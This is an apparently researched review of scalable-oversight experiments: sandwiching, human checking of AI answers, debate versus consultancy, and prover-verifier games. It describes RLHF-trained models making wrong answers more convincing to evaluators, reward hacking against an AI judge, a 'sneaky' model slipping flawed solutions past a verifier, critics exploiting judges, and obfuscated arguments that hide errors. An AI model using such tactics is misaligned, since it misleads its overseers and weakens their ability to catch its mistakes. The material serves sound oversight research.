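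Other participants similarly asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and made it explain its steps. They learned to trust its facts more than its long arguments or arithmetic.

On QuALITY, the most useful request participants could make was for a quotation, which they could check by searching the text. Labelers in OpenAI's 2022 experiment could similarly check a critique of a summary against the passage. MMLU participants had no document to search, so they could check the model's answers only against their own knowledge and its other replies.

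Some of this gain comes from skilled prompting, which needs little human judgment. The Anthropic team noted that simple, systematic prompting habits seemed to make the model argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. Software could apply the same habits, so part of the ten-point lead over the model may reflect how poorly the researchers could draw out its knowledge in 2022.

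### More confident than right

Participants also said how sure they were of each answer.

| | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with model | QuALITY, alone | QuALITY, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 75.4% | 48.6% | 76.8% |

On QuALITY, people without the model were underconfident, and its help brought their confidence close to their accuracy. On MMLU, where they couldn't look anything up, the model's help raised their confidence by 26 points and their accuracy by 18. The average gap between the two grew from 6 points to 12.

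When the four participants' votes were combined, confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. They included about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes. A supervisor who sent only the answers below 99% confidence to an expert would have caught about six of the 22. On QuALITY, by the same arithmetic, 11 of the group's 14 mistakes came with maximum confidence.

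The team published one conversation that went wrong. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a well-known 1939 experiment. The participant followed the recommended method, asking true-or-false questions and starting afresh each time. The model answered that the democratic group had been the most productive and denied that the authoritarian one had. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". One warning sign was a reply that put a "participative" style ahead of both the authoritarian and the democratic styles, which contradicted what the model had said before. Someone who knew the experiment might have stopped there, but a non-expert had little reason to.

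People became overconfident even though the assistant was meant only to help them and the set-up didn't reward it for misleading them. The assistant often couldn't detect its own mistakes.

### Where the experiment departs from the protocol

The researchers graded answers with the keys that came with the two datasets instead of using experts. This saved money and avoided disputes, but it confined the study to questions with one correct option, which are not fuzzy in Cotra's sense. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so its training had in effect prepared the model for them.

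The participants also learned the correct answer after each question. The Anthropic team did this so that people could find out which strategies worked, but it removed the hardest part of the inner loop, which is deciding without feedback when to trust a method. The feedback probably had little effect on the scores. Accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Everyone did those questions first, so any skill they picked up would have raised their unassisted scores and made the model look less helpful.

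Ten people began the study, and the researchers dropped two who did too well without help. One seemed to be exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though the team couldn't fully rule out cheating. The design requires some exclusion of this kind, since a person who beats the model isn't a non-expert. But the model might have helped these two least, so the average uplift for an unselected group could be smaller.

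Finally, nobody retrained the model on the participants' decisions. Cotra proposed training the model on the laypeople's judgments and then testing how good the trained model is. Without that step, the experiment can't show whether training would have made the model more accurate or better at producing the kind of wrong answer that participants confidently accepted.

The researchers list most of these limits themselves and say the results are not strong enough to justify using the technique where the stakes are high. They still call the experiment a proof of concept because their aim was mainly methodological. They wanted to show that current models and unaided people both already fall short of experts on some tasks, so researchers can compare oversight techniques now instead of waiting for superhuman systems. The experiment shows this, and also shows that even a very simple technique can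 produce a measurable gain on such tasks.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The gain may have a less demanding explanation than participants catching the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that longer ones tended to end in wrong answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

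This doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm, since people naturally talk for longer about questions they find hard. But it fits a simple strategy, which is to answer the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right on a share *a* of the rest. Then this strategy scores

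$$T = k + (1 - k)\,a$$

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole MMLU result. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so the unaided score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 43%. If the person defers to the model on the other 57% of questions and it gets 57.2% of those right, the combined score is about 76%, close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%.

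The close match is partly luck. People don't know exactly which of their answers are right, and the model probably does worse than average on questions that people find hard. Still, the calculation shows that a team can do much better than either member without anyone detecting a mistake.

On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat below the 76.8% that participants achieved, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and its result. One of them later read some of the transcripts and concluded that people were better readers than the models of 2022. In the first transcript he opened, the model quoted an excerpt to support its answer, but the excerpt supported a different option, and the participant noticed. The participant was really checking the model's answer, but this relied on a human advantage that newer models have probably erased.

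Neither source of uplift is likely to last. Once a model knows everything its supervisor knows, *k* contributes nothing, and a person who defers selectively can't do better than one who always defers. The supervisor then has to recognise bad answers on subjects the model knows more about.

### Questions that people could not answer

Recchia and colleagues designed two studies to test this. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the grammar and translation of Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Each question had two options, and the researchers selected questions so that the AI's own answer was right exactly 75% of the time. They told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

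In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, three that GPT-3.5 had got right when asked directly and one that it had got wrong. The instructions described strategies that had helped Anthropic's participants, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. Talking to GPT-3.5 raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. Copying its original answers would have given them 75%, and the difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant.

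Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 had given the correct answer when the participant asked, so there was no mistake to catch. In 40 others, the participant found a contradiction in its replies, worked out the answer from several of them, or did both.

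The researchers point out that contradictions are an unreliable clue. A model that is consistently mistaken or lies competently won't produce any.

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before the conversation. This was meant to stop them from settling on the model's answer too early. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

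### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes per question without web access may be too little for serious checking, so the second study gave people more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any other AI. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the first thing to look up was the exact meaning of two Lojban verbs.

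The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. In the first round, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in a second, smaller round, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for each correct answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

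More troubling, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, even when that answer was wrong. They had rated each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. The same thing happened in the round with bonuses for accuracy. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. For instance, an answer about contract law might state a genuine rule but misapply it. A reader who looks up the rule and finds that it is real may become more confident in the conclusion too.

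Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have pulled everyone towards its own accuracy of 75%, which would help weak participants and hold back strong ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the experimenters had recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

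Together with Anthropic's experiment, these results suggest when a person adds something to a model's answers.

| Experiment | Score from guessing | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, MMLU | 25% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Anthropic, QuALITY | 25% | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia, conversation | 50% | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia, online research | 50% | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |

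In Anthropic's experiment, people brought a lot of knowledge or reading skill. In the conversation study, participants did hardly better than guessing, so they had little to add and no good way to tell which of the model's answers to reject. The result in the last row is harder to explain. People who researched the questions could answer them nearly as well as GPT-4, so they should have done better with both. Confirmation bias is a plausible reason they didn't.

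Experiments outside alignment research suggest the same thing. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the mathematics experiment by Wen and colleagues, people helped by a stronger model did outperform it, but they could already solve a fair share of the problems unaided.

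The evidence against simple techniques is limited because both of Recchia's studies used two-option questions and models that are now several generations old. We can also infer little about more elaborate methods from the finding that an argument on each side or a list of search suggestions did not help. The researchers did, however, set a standard that most earlier work had not met, which is that human judges using an oversight protocol should do better than judges who simply read a modern frontier model's preferred answer and its argument for it. In 2025 they knew of no published test that had shown this. Debate experiments had mostly used an easier comparison, with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

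### Grading a document instead of an answer

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) moves closer to the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind. It applies the sandwich design to product requirement documents, which set out what a piece of software should do before anyone builds it. A user who knows little about software development can't fully specify what they want or reliably verify what the model produces. The model can write a complete document that still isn't what the user wanted. An expert who takes no part in writing the document evaluates it afterwards. The aim is for a non-expert's supervision to produce a document as close to the user's intention as an expert's would.

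This design restores the human grader whom Anthropic had replaced with an answer key. The non-expert also contributes knowledge of what they want, which a more capable model doesn't automatically have, whereas on MMLU a better model could know everything a participant knew. People may therefore remain useful for longer in steering a model towards their goals than in checking its facts. However, the ground truth is less certain, because the expert has to judge how well a document matches an intention that the user never fully put into words.

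### What the result has come to stand for

People still cite the 2022 experiment in arguments about how hard alignment will be. In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the hard parts of alignment are still to come. A commenter replied that each generation of AI can help people align the next, slightly smarter one, as in a proof by induction. "The sandwiching paper tested this, and it worked wonderfully," he wrote. He said that people helped by an AI with some expertise could supervise a stronger, misaligned model.

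The comment doesn't give the paper's title, but the replies make clear that it means Anthropic's 2022 study. In one reply, a member of Recchia's team said that he and his colleagues had followed up "the paper in question" and then discussed its MMLU and QuALITY results. The study did not test the step that the commenter describes. It used one model as both the assistant and the system under supervision, so no weaker AI helped anyone to supervise a stronger one, and there was no next generation. The model made errors and failed to use what it knew, but it showed no sign of goals that conflicted with its users'.

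Another reader objected that the team had beaten the model only because people were still better than it at certain things, which would not be true of a broadly superhuman system. He was more impressed that people had gained knowledge from the model that they lacked. But he asked whether the model's training had included answers from experts. If so, experts had already done part of the supervision, and Cotra had wanted to exclude them. Even if not, the model had been trained on a great deal of text by experts who answer questions correctly. The right prompt might lead it to imitate them, but there is no text by superhuman experts for a later model to imitate.

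The commenter answered that the purpose is to make people better supervisors, so what matters is whether the people improve. He found the results encouraging but agreed that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models, or use a weak model to help supervise a somewhat stronger one. Hubinger also saw the step-by-step plan as the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, but he reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although OpenAI's code reviewer arguably comes close.

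To test the induction step, researchers would need at least three models of increasing ability. People would use the weakest model to supervise the second on questions that neither they nor the weakest model could answer, then train the second on the resulting judgments. They would then use the second model to supervise the third, while experts who took no part in the training measured how much accuracy each step lost. Engels and colleagues analysed nested games with a similar structure, but models played every part.

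## Checking answers and advice that have been optimised to convince

In almost all experiments so far, people checked answers from models that had not been trained to convince them. In practice, developers use checkers' verdicts to choose among answers and to train the next model, and both uses favour answers the checker accepts, including flawed ones. Experiments with people and with AI judges suggest that such training can make wrong answers more convincing without making right ones more common. Adding a second AI adviser to argue against the first helps in some settings, most reliably where the judge can verify part of what the two sides say.

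### Many attempts against one checker

A checker's average accuracy describes a single attempt. If the checker catches a share *c* of flawed answers, and each check is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* flawed answers gets through is

$$1 - c^n$$

Assisted labelers in OpenAI's 2022 experiment caught 45% of planted flaws. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three flawed answers gets through is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 flawed attempts, the checker would need a catch rate of about 99.9%. At 99%, at least one of the 100 would still get through 63% of the time.

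This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one the checker rates highest is making repeated attempts, and so is a programmer who regenerates code until the reviewer reports no more problems.

The formula assumes that each check is independent of the others, which is rarely true of real flaws. Suppose a checker can detect only half of all flaws, and catches those 90% of the time. Its average catch rate is still 45%. If a model makes the same mistake in all three attempts, and the checker is equally likely to be able or unable to detect it, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 64%, not the 91% the formula gives. The formula therefore overstates the risk from a model that repeats the same mistake, but it understates the risk from a model trained on the checker's verdicts, because *c* falls during training.

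Checking the same answer several times has a similar weakness. If each check had an independent 45% chance of finding the flaw, eight checks would find it 99% of the time. But a checker with the blind spot just described would catch only about half of all flaws, because repeating the check doesn't help it find flaws it can't detect. Repeated checks also reject more good answers. If a checker wrongly objects to 10% of good answers and one objection is enough to reject an answer, eight independent checks will reject 57% of good answers.

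In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Averaging the votes reduced the judge's random errors but could not correct the errors it made consistently. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. The reward kept rising during training, but the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the key, and the solutions became less accurate after an early peak.

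### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in people. They trained two small open models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training, without telling them which was which.

One model answered questions about stories from QuALITY, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes with the story, the question and the argument. The other model wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

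The researchers trained the story model twice, with different reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied mostly on simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
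|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. In one setting, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

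The team also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. As with planted and natural flaws, success at finding deliberate deception did not carry over to errors that arose unintentionally.

The study's relevance to ordinary RLHF is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training program had cut the stories very short. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received no story text at all. The model therefore had little chance to earn reward for correct answers, but it could still earn reward for convincing ones. The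 program also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and his co-authors then repeated the training in one of the three settings, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing.

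The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measures how strong the incentive is in normal practice. Their objection is persuasive for tasks that raters can check. It is weaker for scalable oversight, because there a reward model without the story is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who can't tell what is true. But the supervised model also lacked the story, whereas a system more capable than its supervisors would often know the right answer and could be rewarded for giving it.

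### Arguments for both sides

A judge might do better with help from someone who has an incentive to expose the flaw. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Training can make advisers more persuasive in either set-up, but in debate the opponent improves too. The proposal is based on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

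The first tests with people were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question, using up to three short quotations per argument. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could open the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not help, and workers did best with the quotations alone.

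The writers had not responded to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments and used 16 selected judges, who had five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. When judges had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, about 13–14% of their first-round answers were wrong, with or without the arguments.

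In both experiments the judges could open the story, so they didn't depend on the arguments. Reading the arguments also left them less time to search the text, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

### Quotations that a judge can trust

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters had the whole story, but the judge saw only what they wrote and quoted. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word. The judge could ask questions, and could prolong the debate for a small deduction from their score.

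Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies and needed 61% as much quoted text.

The highlighted quotations gave judges something they could rely on without trusting either adviser. Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts his pilot. The dishonest debater quotes the captain telling the pilot, "I trust you with my life." The judge can be sure the captain says this, but not that he means it. If the captain later admits to a friend that he was lying, the other debater can quote that too, and the judge can compare two passages that are both certain to be in the story. In a consultancy, the judge may never learn that the second passage exists.

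The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. The researchers expect more skilled advisers to make the first problem worse and the second less common.

Relying on quotations works well only if a few short passages can settle the question. The researchers left out questions that one or two sentences would answer, but the answers to the rest were still somewhere in a text of a few thousand words. Someone judging a research proposal or a large program might need to see far more of it before any quotation meant much.

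When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to show. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using AI advisers of different strengths and again hiding a text from the judge. Recchia and colleagues report that the judges in this study tended to agree more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debate, by contrast, optimising the advisers for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. This contrast matters more for oversight than debate's lead at any one level of skill, because it suggests that debate could improve as models do.

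It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the advisers arguing with each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate QuALITY questions before an AI judge. They also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a case for each answer but the advisers don't respond to each other.

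| What the judge saw | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for nearly all the improvement on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Debate's advantage over a single consultant is therefore weak evidence that advisers successfully refute each other's claims. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues more broadly that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment, and that using it makes the comparison between debate and consultancy incorrect.

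### Judges who have the same information

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to make advisers more knowledgeable, but the judge then lacks only information. A supervisor of a more capable system might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind also tested debates in which the advisers had no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate in those tests did not consistently beat a judge answering the question directly.

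One reason may be that the advisers had little to add. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. If the judge is already as good as the debaters, the debate gives it more text to read without adding any ability it lacks.

Human judges have since had some success without a hidden text. In a 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19, judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates and 60.0% after consultancies, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and the risks of "mirror life". For each topic they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about them. They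 arranged for about half the participants in each condition to begin with a mistaken view of the topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. But people in the debate condition started lower, so they had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people judged debates and about 80 judged consultancies, too few to establish a nine-point difference in final accuracy. Even 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The result shows that debate can move people away from a mistaken view, but it doesn't show that they can then be relied on to judge correctly.

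More confident participants were somewhat more likely to be right. Of those who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 75% of the roughly one in four who were at least 85% confident. Combining judgments also helped, with groups improving from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted people's votes by confidence. Discussing the debate with others made no difference.

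AI judges did less well. When they started without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models did not change significantly. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, even when they voted independently. Every panel member in the voting experiments was a copy of the same model, so the judges probably shared many mistakes.

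### Training against an opponent

Most debate experiments measure a judge's accuracy without training anything on the verdicts. In their 2026 study of mathematics, Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could stop the judge from deteriorating during training. The same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. It earned the judge's votes for a solution when writing it and the votes against when criticising it.

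With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the answer key. The two-point gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That stability is more useful than the gain, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

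The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials with no limit on the length of its critiques, it soon won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers prevented this by setting limits of up to 150 words, though that left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A weaker judge deteriorated faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic partly offset this.

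Another of their tests suggests why progress stopped short of the answer-key result. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a bad answer and explaining what is wrong with it, though here an unresponsive or inconsistent judge may also contribute.

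Developers can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They found that training only for correct answers can make the reasoning harder for people to follow and check. Their method trains a small verifier alongside two other models. A "helpful" model tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" model tries to get wrong solutions past it. As the models trained, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky model's.

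Whether answers became easier to check therefore depended on the aim of the model writing them. A developer who can't tell which aim a model has learned can rely less on its clear writing as a safeguard. The method also needed known correct answers during training, though Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few or none.

### Advisers who out-persuade experts

AI advisers may now be considerably more persuasive than the consultants in the 2023 experiment, who were mostly student debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competition, using four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked to a persuader, and rated it again.

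The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, the AI systems still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to charity.

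AI lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the human debaters' speed and message length. A length cap also restrained the critic in Kenton's mathematics experiment, and the human debates in 2023 had strict limits on every turn. Such limits may protect judges from some of the pressure, but they also restrict advisers who tell the truth.

These experiments measured changes in attitudes and donations. The policy proposals had no answer key, so the results don't show how often AI could persuade a careful checker to accept something false. But they suggest that the 74% accuracy of judges facing human consultants may overstate how accurate a supervisor would be when relying on a single AI adviser with a reason to mislead. People in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment were overconfident even though their assistant had no reason to mislead them.

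### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate relies on the honest adviser being able to show the judge where the other side has gone wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no solution to them.

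The problem arises because a judge can't follow a long argument whole, so the debaters have to break it up. Debater A divides the main claim into parts, debater B chooses one to dispute, and they divide that again until they reach something the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out every step would take too long even for an AI, so a debate has to follow a single path through the argument. B must therefore know which path leads to the error.

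Large numbers provide an example. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may take any computer too long to find. Suppose A claims that such a number is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. B knows that one is false but can't tell which, and has only a one in 1,000 chance of picking it at random. If B picks a true claim, A can defend it and win.

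B could object that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest B could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell which objection was true. A judge who always sided with B would reject every true conclusion that needs a long argument, and one who always sided with A would accept many false ones.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, B estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to pick the false one, and A has to show that an estimate is wrong. In the example, B can give every claim a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates imply that about one of the 1,000 claims is false, which is enough to undermine A's conclusion. If A can't find the factor either, A can't improve on B's estimates, so B can win without locating the error.

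The proof depends on the honest debater having a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. The argument about factors is not stable. If the number is prime, all 1,000 claims are true, but B could still give each of them 99.9%, and those errors of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The method protects judges from obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on some true conclusions, unless the honest debater can find a stable argument for them. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for oversight have such arguments.

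The proof also assumes the two debaters have comparable computing power, so it doesn't cover a weak critic facing a much stronger author. Some researchers who admired the mathematics thought the proof shouldn't much change anyone's view about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice, and they wanted experiments.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate also assume that human judgments define what is correct, whereas a real person may carry out a check wrongly. Occasional mistakes may average out over many debates, but Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that consistent errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. A debater that has learned which small questions people reliably get wrong has a reason to steer every argument towards those questions.

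## Tasks that have no answer key

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers knew the right answer before anyone started checking. Critics of assisted checking worry most about work whose right answer nobody knows, such as a design with a danger the buyer never thought to ask about, or a safety argument that no expert can grade. No experiment has yet shown that AI help lets people check such work reliably. The closest studies suggest that AI reviewers can name many of the flaws that experts find in open-ended research, and that AI agents do much better research when a benchmark can score it than when someone has to judge it.

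### Not knowing what to ask

When Cotra proposed sandwiching, Wentworth replied that such projects would most likely fail because "you get what you can measure", which in this case is people's approval. He gave the example of someone who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator. That person presumably wants a generator that nobody can turn into a bomb, but may not know enough to ask about it. The design could pass every check the person thinks of and still be a disaster.

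Participants in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment didn't have to decide what mattered, because the question writers had already done so. Each question came with four options, one of them correct. Judges in the debate experiments also chose between given answers.

Critique experiments come closer to Wentworth's case, because nobody tells the critic what to look for. The user who asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files in one directory didn't mention symbolic links, but CriticGPT did. A critic that warned about the bomb would help a person in the same way, since anyone would see that the warning mattered. It is less clear that a critic would give that warning. Critics in these experiments learned mostly from flaws that people had noticed or planted, so they had little practice raising problems that none of their trainers would have thought of.

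Wentworth also compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Cotra's experts correspond to an owner who also knows the law. Wentworth expected that owner to write a better contract than the pair, and said people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. He thought there was an 80% chance that nobody can solve sandwiching across domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought he might be right, but said that researchers had hardly tried yet and that trying might produce that progress.

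The analogy suggests only that help won't bring a non-expert up to an expert's level, which is a narrower conclusion than Wentworth draws. Most business owners presumably write better contracts with a lawyer than without one, so the help can still be worth having.

Defenders of Cotra's proposal replied that an owner who could study law for a year might do as well as the expert, and that AI could supply the equivalent of that year by splitting the work. One of them imagined using an army of clones to choose a house. Some clones would each examine one feature of one neighbourhood, such as safety or prices. Others would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and a third group would compare the verdicts.

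Splitting up a judgement makes each part easier to check, and this works well if somebody has a complete list of features. But if no clone thinks to ask about flooding, adding more clones to measure prices won't help. The defenders acknowledged that they don't know whether many people who each think briefly can match one person who thinks for a long time.

### Flaws that are hard to point to

In the summary and code experiments, whoever planted a flaw also wrote down what it was, so every planted flaw was one that a person could describe in a few sentences. The written descriptions make it easy to mark whether a checker found the flaw, but the experiments leave out work that is wrong in a way nobody can easily point to. Models already identify some bad summaries without being able to explain what is wrong with them.

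In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus. Others are a serious safety concern because people systematically misjudge them.

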